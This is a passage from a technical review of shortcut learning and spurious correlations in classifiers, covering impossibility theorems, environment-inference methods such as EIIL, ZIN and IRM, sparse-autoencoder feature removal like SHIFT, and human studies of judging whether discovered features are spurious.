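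They trained several methods on data from each process and tested them on images where the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time. One was EIIL (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, 2020), which infers environments from the predictions of an ordinary classifier. Another was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with ColoredMNIST. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. All the methods used class labels.

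| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, digit is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The first three methods had statistically identical training data in both experiments, so each should have learned nearly the same classifier both times. EIIL succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other because the test changed. The stated error rates imply that no single classifier can exceed about 55% accuracy on both tests. IRM did well on both because the environment labels show which feature's error rate changes.

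### What auxiliary information must add

Full environment labels may not be necessary. Lin and colleagues consider an auxiliary variable Z that accompanies each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, uses Z to divide the examples into environments. It looks for the division that makes the model's features seem most unstable, while the model learns to avoid unstable features. If ρ(Z) is the environment assigned to an example, the method needs two conditions, which one can write as conditional mutual information:

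1. I(label; ρ(Z) | invariant features) = 0 for every possible division ρ.
2. For each spurious feature, I(label; ρ(Z) | that feature) is above some positive constant for at least one division ρ.

The first condition means that Z adds no information about the label once the causes are known, and the second means that Z can be used to identify every spurious feature as unstable. If Z is the true environment in ColoredMNIST, it adds exactly zero bits about the label given the digit and about 0.014 bits given the colour. This evidence against colour is small compared with the 0.39 bits that colour carries about the label in the mixed data.

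Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to identify the invariant features. They also prove that ZIN can fail if either condition does not hold. The proofs apply to choosing among features that are already separate, and they extend to linear mixtures of features. They do not guarantee that ZIN will work with a deep network that has to extract the features from pixels.

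Environments inferred freely from the training images and labels violate the first condition. For example, if each class becomes its own environment, the environment reveals the label and even the true cause looks unstable. EIIL can assign every training example separately, so this result applies to it. When EIIL works, it is because its reference classifier happened to learn the spurious feature.

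In a CelebA test, the label was "smiling" and gender was the spurious attribute. ERM reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN had no gender labels but used other hand-labelled attributes as Z, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". It also reached 47.6% with one attribute, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may partly be an effect of smiling. If so, it violates the first condition, because it contains information about the label that the causes don't. Users have to judge such cases from their knowledge of the subject.

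### A related theorem without class labels

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a different impossibility result, for a learner that has only the inputs, without class labels, and tries to recover the independent hidden factors that generated them. They showed that one can always transform two or more such factors into new ones with the same joint distribution, each depending on all of the old ones. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and the resulting models generate the same inputs.

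If a and b are independent standard normal variables, then so are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The mutual information within each pair is zero, so a penalty on it can't distinguish the original pair from the mixed one. The theorem also covers distributions without this rotational symmetry, such as uniform ones.

The two theorems concern different steps. Locatello and colleagues show that inputs alone aren't enough to separate the factors. Lin and colleagues show that even if colour and digit are already in separate blocks, mixed data with class labels aren't enough to identify which one is invariant. Class labels can help with separation, as in Chroma-VAE, but they don't show whether the separated feature is the shortcut.

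Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated but their means more correlated. This adds to the doubts about Chroma-VAE, whose second classifier takes the means as input.

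### Two environments that cancel out

In the ColoredMNIST example, colour is at least a better predictor than the digit, so a rule could choose between them, rightly or wrongly. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give an example where even that difference disappears. Their inputs are graphs, such as molecules, that combine a stable piece and a spurious piece. The stable piece gives the wrong label 20% of the time in both environments. The spurious piece is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 30% in the second. If the errors are independent, the examples divide as follows:

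| Pieces that match the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Stable piece only | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Spurious piece only | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In the mixture, each feature is wrong 20% of the time and carries 0.28 bits about the label, so swapping their names would not change any number in the last column. With environment labels, it is obvious which feature is spurious, because only its error rate changes between environments.

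Chen and colleagues point out that auxiliary information like Z is often unavailable and that verifying its conditions requires more assumptions. They propose a different assumption, *variation consistency*, under which the same piece is the better predictor in every environment. This assumption rules out their own example, and they say it also resolves the one from Lin and colleagues.

However, both processes in that earlier example satisfy the assumption, since colour is the better predictor in every environment of each. Variation consistency alone therefore can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' method, which builds on variation consistency, also trains an assistant model that they say must be "prone to distribution shifts". This adds a further assumption, that the assistant is sensitive to the spurious feature.

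### ColoredMNIST with the noise rates exchanged

Many label-free methods in effect treat the more predictive feature as the shortcut. In the version of ColoredMNIST with a single training set, colour mispredicts the label 10% of the time and the digit class 25%, so this rule correctly removes colour. If the two error rates were swapped, the rule would remove the digit, even though the user still wants the digit and colour's relation to the label is still the one that changes.

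| | Original rates | Exchanged rates |
|---|---|---|
| Information colour carries about the label | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Information digit class carries about the label | 0.19 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Feature the rule removes | Colour | Digit |
| Accuracy on reversed data without the rule | 10% | 90% |
| Accuracy on reversed data with the rule | 75% | 25% |

These accuracies are for ideal classifiers that follow a single feature. When the rates are exchanged, a network that follows the digit has no shortcut to remove, but the rule still removes a feature and leaves a classifier that depends on colour.

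Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou built a dataset of this kind, ReverseColoredMNIST, in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022). They report that every method they describe as seeking the second-easiest feature to find, including LfF and JTT, fails on it.

To find where EIIL fails, Creager and colleagues varied how often the digit class gave the wrong label, while colour gave the wrong label 15% of the time on average. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the digit's error rate was above 20%. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. When they replaced the reference classifier with one hand-coded to follow colour, EIIL did well at every error rate. The failure at low error rates therefore came from how EIIL finds the shortcut, since it could remove colour once colour had been identified.

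At least one method without environment labels avoids this failure. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) kept the digit's error rate at 20% and raised colour's from 10% to 30%. EIIL failed as colour became less predictive, but the paper's own method, EDNIL, performed comparably to IRM with the true environments. The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that EDNIL succeeds because of some other assumption that suits ColoredMNIST, and that the same training data would mislead it if colour were the cause.

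### Simplicity as an open assumption

The theorems cover every possible distribution, but practitioners only need methods that work on their own data. Locatello and colleagues say of their own result that real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit. If real shortcuts are usually simpler than core features, or if networks learn them earlier, a method can reasonably rely on that. All machine learning depends on some such assumption, and this one is testable.

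Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give evidence from Waterbirds. They separated the birds from their backgrounds by hand and tracked how a network responded to each during training. For landbirds on land, the largest group, the response to the background settled much faster than the response to the bird. They also write the assumption as an inequality:

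shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

Here α is the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the class, and "strength" is an unspecified measure of how readily a network learns a feature. In a simplified model of training, they prove that if the inequality holds, then for some period at the start, the network's expected output gives a loss below ln 2 on every example where the shortcut works and above ln 2 on every exception. A network that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of ln 2. Early losses would therefore separate the examples where the shortcut works from the exceptions without group labels.

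The inequality requires the shortcut to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, but twice as strong at 0.75 and ten times as strong at 0.55. Early losses should therefore be a poor guide when the correlation is weak or the core feature is easy to learn, as when a disease turns the skin yellow and the shortcut is a subtle texture left by one camera. But a user can't check the inequality in advance, because the two strengths are unknown in a new dataset.

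*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes how a shortcut's early lead over the core feature can become permanent. Both features grow at first, but once the shortcut is large enough, it suppresses the growth of the core feature. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the input dimension grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network kept the shortcut but eventually learned the core feature too, in a separate group of neurons. According to the paper, training may not divide into a shortcut phase and a core phase, which makes it hard to know when to inspect an early network.

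Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when they did not fully train the reference classifier. It raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% without group labels in training, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO. The assumption was evidently useful there, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it "happens to be true" in benchmarks such as ColoredMNIST because their makers designed them to make ERM fail. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

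A defender could answer that people look for a correction only after ordinary training has failed on new data. With the exchanged rates, ERM would do well on reversed data, so the user would have no reason to remove anything. Creager and colleagues similarly suggest using a reference classifier whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of shift expected in use. This is probably the best practical defence of these methods, but it relies on data from outside the training distribution. A drop in accuracy also shows only that some of what the network learned doesn't transfer. If the network learned a mixture of shortcut and core features, removing everything it learned first would still do harm.

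Methods that rely on simplicity can also identify different features as the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a method that uses early losses would flag the background, while one that limits capacity, as Chroma-VAE does, could flag the bird.

### Recent results with environments or pairs

Data from multiple environments can supply information that a single dataset lacks. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the causal graph, provided that the causal model has no cycles and its hidden noise has a one-to-one relation to the observed variables. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) finds that differences between environments can resolve an ambiguity that remains when the environments are alike. One of its conditions is that spurious predictors can't exactly compensate for a true predictor that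 the model leaves out.

*SplitJEPA* (2026) instead uses corresponding observations in which some hidden factors stay the same and others vary. Photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds would be an example. The paper proves that a network can separate the two groups of factors without a decoder, although the factors within each group may remain mixed. Whoever collects such pairs decides what stays the same, and so supplies the information that class labels lack.

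None of these results contradicts the theorem of Lin and colleagues, because none starts from a single mixed dataset with only class labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty can persist even with environment labels. In the paper's linear model, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the spurious ones have the same relation to the label in every environment. If that relation varies for all the spurious features, doubling the variation reduces the number of examples needed to about a quarter. In a synthetic test, increasing the variation sixfold raised the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%. Data from a few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from many similar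 ones.

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can. This result depends on an unproved assumption about computational hardness and concerns the worst case. They also list conditions under which efficient methods work, and think ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly satisfy one of these conditions.

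Comparing data across environments can show whether a feature's relationship to the label is stable, but not whether the user wants the model to rely on that feature. If every hospital in a study printed the same marker on its positive scans, the marker would predict the diagnosis equally well at each one, and a method that selects stable features would keep it.

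## Comparing discovered features with human judgement

If class-labelled data can't show which feature is unwanted, someone has to supply that judgement. Researchers have done this by methods ranging from asking crowd workers about thousands of features to giving a network a single word. A little human input often improves accuracy a great deal. There is much less evidence on whether people would independently judge the discovered features to be spurious.

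### Three outcomes that papers often merge

A method for finding shortcuts can succeed in three ways. Its classifier can become more accurate on balanced or inverted test data. The method can recover a shortcut the researchers already knew about. Or people who don't know what the shortcut is can look at the feature the method found and agree that a classifier for this task shouldn't use it.

A method can improve accuracy without identifying the known shortcut. The feature-swapping method of Lee and colleagues improved accuracy on face photographs, although its shortcut classifier identified gender no better than guessing. A method can also find the Waterbirds background and still leave enough of it in the task features for a new classifier to use. Recovering a known shortcut doesn't establish independent agreement with human judgement, because a benchmark's makers decide in advance what counts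 as its shortcut, as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they added colour to ColoredMNIST.

### How often people call a feature spurious

The most direct evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started with a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because the units of such networks are often easier to interpret. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the highest products, which required no shortcut labels.

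Five crowd workers then judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They also saw a definition of the class and some example photographs. The workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most of them chose one of the last two, as with fingers in pictures of the class "band aid".

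In a sample of 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 pairs spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes, bringing the spurious total to 630 of 5,000 pairs, or 12.6%. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers took part in the extension and made about 140 judgements each.

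Picking one of these features at random and calling it the shortcut would therefore contradict the workers about seven times in eight, so a useful rule for finding shortcuts has to agree with them much more often.

The workers only had to decide whether a feature belonged to the object, which is a narrower question than whether a user would want the feature. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals that have no location in the image, such as gender, which is the usual shortcut in CelebA. The majority rule also counts a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one, so the result doesn't show how much the workers disagreed.

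### Reading the units of a variational autoencoder

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, leave the final decision to a person. They train a β-VAE without class labels, then use the class labels to shortlist units that are related to the class. They score each unit in two ways:

1. The *maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance* compares the unit's values in different classes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values of one class to match the distribution of another. If two classes have distributions of the same shape, centred on 0 and 2, the distance is 2. The score is the largest distance between any two classes.
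2. *Predictiveness* comes from a linear classifier trained on the frozen code. It is the sum of the absolute weights that the classifier gives to the unit, over all classes.

Both scores depend on the unit's scale, but in opposite directions. Doubling a unit's values doubles the first score and halves the weight the classifier needs. Müller and colleagues limit this problem by choosing settings that give every unit about the same variance as the prior. The scores serve much the same purpose as the correlation SITAR uses to place its noise, except that here they only determine what a person looks at.

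The reviewer examines each shortlisted unit through a *latent traversal*, which varies the unit from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset while holding the others fixed. The decoder turns each step into an image. A partial reconstruction, by contrast, replaces a whole block of units at once. As a check, the reviewer also looks at the real images with the most extreme values of each shortlisted unit.

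Müller and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The table shows where the unit that encoded the shortcut ranked among all the units.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof (real or fake speech) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| ColoredMNIST (digits) | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
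| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality (good or bad fruit) | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

They conclude that a reviewer needs to look at only the top three units. But three is the worst rank in the table, so the rule comes from the same six datasets that support it. The results also don't report what the other top units encoded. Two units ranked above gender on CelebA, and the table doesn't show whether a reviewer wrongly called them shortcuts.

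The paper refers to "a human judge" but doesn't say how many reviewers there were or describe any blinding. Five of the six shortcuts were already known, and Müller had co-written the earlier paper on the silence in the speech data. The sixth is in Lemon Quality, a set of 2,533 photographs in which close-ups tend to show bad lemons and more distant shots tend to show good ones. This shortcut is plausibly a new discovery, but the paper doesn't mention any independent reviewer who confirmed it.

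On CelebA, traversals revealed a gender shortcut that heatmaps missed. The heatmaps highlighted hair, forehead and eyes, while the traversal visibly changed the person's apparent gender. On the COVID-19 X-rays, however, the unit that moved the patient within the image also changed the appearance of the lungs. A reviewer could still recognise the shortcut, but deleting that unit would probably remove diagnostic information too.

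### Finding the Waterbirds background and removing it

Yang and colleagues expected Waterbirds to be hard for Chroma-VAE because its shortcut, the background, is so large. Müller and colleagues found the background in one of their top three units. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' expectation because finding a shortcut is easier than removing it.

A reviewer needs only one unit that visibly changes the scene to find the background. The background is a single bit, land or water, and the picture's overall colour may reveal much of it. The trees, waves and shoreline can be spread over many other units without making the background harder to find. Chroma-VAE would have to keep all of those details out of the task part, since the second classifier could use any of them to infer whether the bird is on land or water.

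The experiments also differed. Müller and colleagues used 128 by 128 pixel images, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and the standard training set. Pal and colleagues, who found that Chroma-VAE did badly on Waterbirds, used smaller images and a training set with no exceptions to the shortcut. Müller and colleagues didn't build a robust classifier from their units, so their result doesn't show that splitting the code would work on Waterbirds.

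### Mutual information compared with core and spurious tags

Chung, Han and colleagues tested more directly whether features that predict the class well tend to be spurious. The February 2026 version of their paper *FiLoRA* mainly describes a way to control which features a model uses through instructions such as "ignore the background", which strengthen or weaken small groups of weights added to a frozen model. In an appendix, the researchers rank groups of features by their mutual information with the label, then check whether each group's tags are mostly "core" or mostly "spurious".

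The comparison used three datasets. MM-IMDb contains film posters and plot summaries labelled by genre, while CREMA-D and RAVDESS contain recordings of actors labelled by the emotion they express. The 20 highest-ranked groups included several with mostly spurious tags and others with mostly core ones. In MM-IMDb, appearance and surroundings ranked above several groups that were mainly core. In CREMA-D, surface appearance and visual effects ranked above small facial movements, which have more to do with emotion. In RAVDESS, features of expression, which were mainly core, and surface features, which were mainly spurious, had similar mutual information with the label.

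Chung and colleagues conclude that mutual information alone can't distinguish core from spurious features, as expected from the impossibility results. In another test, they kept only the core features or only the spurious ones and measured how distinct the classes remained. By one measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the two sets differed only slightly, and in a few cases the spurious features separated the classes at least as well as the core features.

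However, the tags probably come from two multimodal Qwen2.5 models and don't represent human judgement. The paper names no human annotators. The models wrote 1,000 instructions for each dataset after seeing examples from it, and the separability test counts the feature groups that appear in each instruction. If the ranking uses the same counts, it measures how a model's mentions of a feature vary with the class, not how often the feature occurs in the images. The feature groups also come from a fixed list, so the comparison doesn't test features discovered in a latent code.

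### Finding features first and judging them afterwards

Other researchers find features without labels and then ask a person which ones are relevant. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds a network's internal activations from a longer code in which only a few units are active at a time. These units often correspond to something a person can name.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use sparse autoencoders in a method called SHIFT. They tested it on short professional biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no exceptions. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then took four steps:

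1. Estimate how much each sparse unit affects the classifier's output, and keep the units with large effects. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each unit most and the words that it makes more likely, then decide whether the unit is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

They judged 55 of the 67 units irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

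| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 units removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT needed 67 human judgements about units and no gender labels. It did as well on average as removing the 55 units that contributed most to predicting gender, and better in the worst group. This is strong evidence that a small amount of human input can replace many labels.

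The SHIFT test is weaker evidence of independent agreement, because Marks and colleagues made the judgements themselves and had chosen gender as the shortcut. The test didn't check whether reviewers who knew nothing about the gender imbalance would have removed the same units, although they present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are.

In the study by Marks and colleagues, 82% of features were judged irrelevant, compared with 12.6% on ImageNet. Marks and colleagues had made gender a perfect predictor and examined only the features that mattered to the resulting classifier. They also asked a different question about each feature. There is probably no general rate at which discovered features are spurious, because it depends so much on the data and on how one selects the features.

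Later tests of SHIFT mostly replaced the human reviewer. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each unit related to gender or profession. They labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the model often missed units that were related. Agreement was only moderate, even though judging whether a unit relates to gender is easier than judging whether it is spurious.

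Other versions use shortcut labels to select the units. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a probe trained to predict the shortcut. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) picks units that are more active, on average, when the shortcut is present. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses gender labels on the same biographies and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with an autoencoder specialised for rare concepts, compared with 76.0% for a general one. These methods can show that a sparse autoencoder isolates a known shortcut, but they don't require anyone to judge whether the units are spurious.

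### How few shortcut labels are enough

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN conference, April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues reduced the number of shortcut labels to as few as 50. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of an image classifier and correlated each unit with a label for whether the shortcut was present. They then set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero and left the classifier unchanged.

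The 50-label setting uses 25 images from each of two groups in the same class, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The 100-label setting uses 25 from each of the four groups. The tests also include photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut is a coloured bandage that appears in half of the benign images and almost none of the malignant ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two image networks.

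| Dataset and network | No correction | DFR, 100 labels | Muting, 100 labels | Muting, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 45.6% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 51.6% |

Muting worked especially well for ResNet50 on skin lesions, where DFR did worse than no correction. On Waterbirds, muting beat DFR with ResNet50 but not with AlexNet. Each test group had only 100 images, so the 3.4-point lead over DFR with 50 labels on Waterbirds is a difference of three or four images.

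Accuracy rose quickly as Ahsan and colleagues muted more units, then stayed about level until they had muted over 70% of them. This plateau makes it easy to choose how many units to mute. But because muting many more units barely changed accuracy, higher accuracy doesn't show that the muted units contained only the shortcut. The researchers used labels to identify which units to mute, and the paper reports no human inspection of what those units encoded.

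### One word in place of group labels

A user can also say what the task is about by naming a *superclass*, a broader category that contains all the classes. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a superclass such as "bird" to settle whether Waterbirds is a dataset of birds or of backgrounds.

Their method, SupER, gives this word to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and computes a map of the regions that CLIP associates with it. SupER divides the code of a β-VAE into a relevant and an irrelevant block, each with its own classifier. Both classifiers learn to predict the class label, but training also pushes the first classifier to rely on the regions in CLIP's map and the second to rely on the rest of the image. Only the first classifier makes the final predictions.

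SupER used no group labels in training. On standard Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 64.9% for ERM. When the training set contained no exceptions, SupER reached 79.7%, compared with 46.4% for ERM and 56.5% for Group DRO, which had group labels but no examples of the missing groups. SupER's 79.7% was close to the 83.0% reached by a network trained and tested on birds with their backgrounds removed.

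On Spawrious, a set of dog images, replacing "dog" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Using two or five prompts instead of one lowered it by about 2.5 points.

A single word also can't resolve every ambiguity. Like heatmaps, CLIP's maps only distinguish regions of an image, so they would help little on ColoredMNIST. In CelebA, the word "person" would cover both hair colour and gender. Based on their theoretical analysis, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping all features related to the superclass when it is uncertain which are stable, so a shortcut on the bird itself could remain.

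### A blinded study of discovered features

People may find a shortcut much more easily if they already know about it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, scores for named concepts or the most influential training images.

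Without the hint, none of the explanations helped participants detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. Even with the hint, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible. In a separate analysis, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps could also suggest that a model relied on a signal it actually ignored. Their study examined explanations of whole classifiers, not divided latent codes, but it is a good reason to be cautious about results from reviewers who already know the answer.

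*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes a human study of a related problem, in which algorithms look for groups of images that a model handles badly. Its design includes a naive baseline for comparison and shows the same group to several people to see whether they describe it in the same way. A study of latent splits could use both ideas:

1. Train and tune the method with class labels only. Include datasets with a planted shortcut, datasets without one, and datasets where nobody knows the answer.
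2. Mix features from the shortcut part with features from the task part and with randomly chosen features that predict the class equally well. Show them in random order without revealing where they came from.
3. Tell reviewers what the classifier is for, but not what the shortcut might be. Ask them to describe each feature, then to say whether the classifier should use it, and let them answer "can't tell".
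4. Have at least five people judge each feature, with specialists for medical images, and report how far their agreement exceeds chance.
5. Edit the images to check that the feature is what the reviewers described and that an ordinary classifier relies on it.

The main result would be how much more often reviewers rejected features from the shortcut part than randomly chosen features. Suppose they rejected 12.6% of the random features, as on ImageNet, and 40% of those from the shortcut part. About 40 independent features of each kind would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

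Another group of reviewers could judge the same Waterbirds features after being told that the classifier is meant to recognise habitats. They should accept the background features and reject the bird features. If they still rejected the background features, they would probably be relying on a general idea of what shortcuts look like instead of considering the task.

No study of this kind seems to have been published for latent splits. The ImageNet study is similar in some respects, since several outside workers judged each feature without being told which were spurious. But its features were the most important units of an ordinary classification layer, and no method had first been used to try to separate the shortcuts from the rest.
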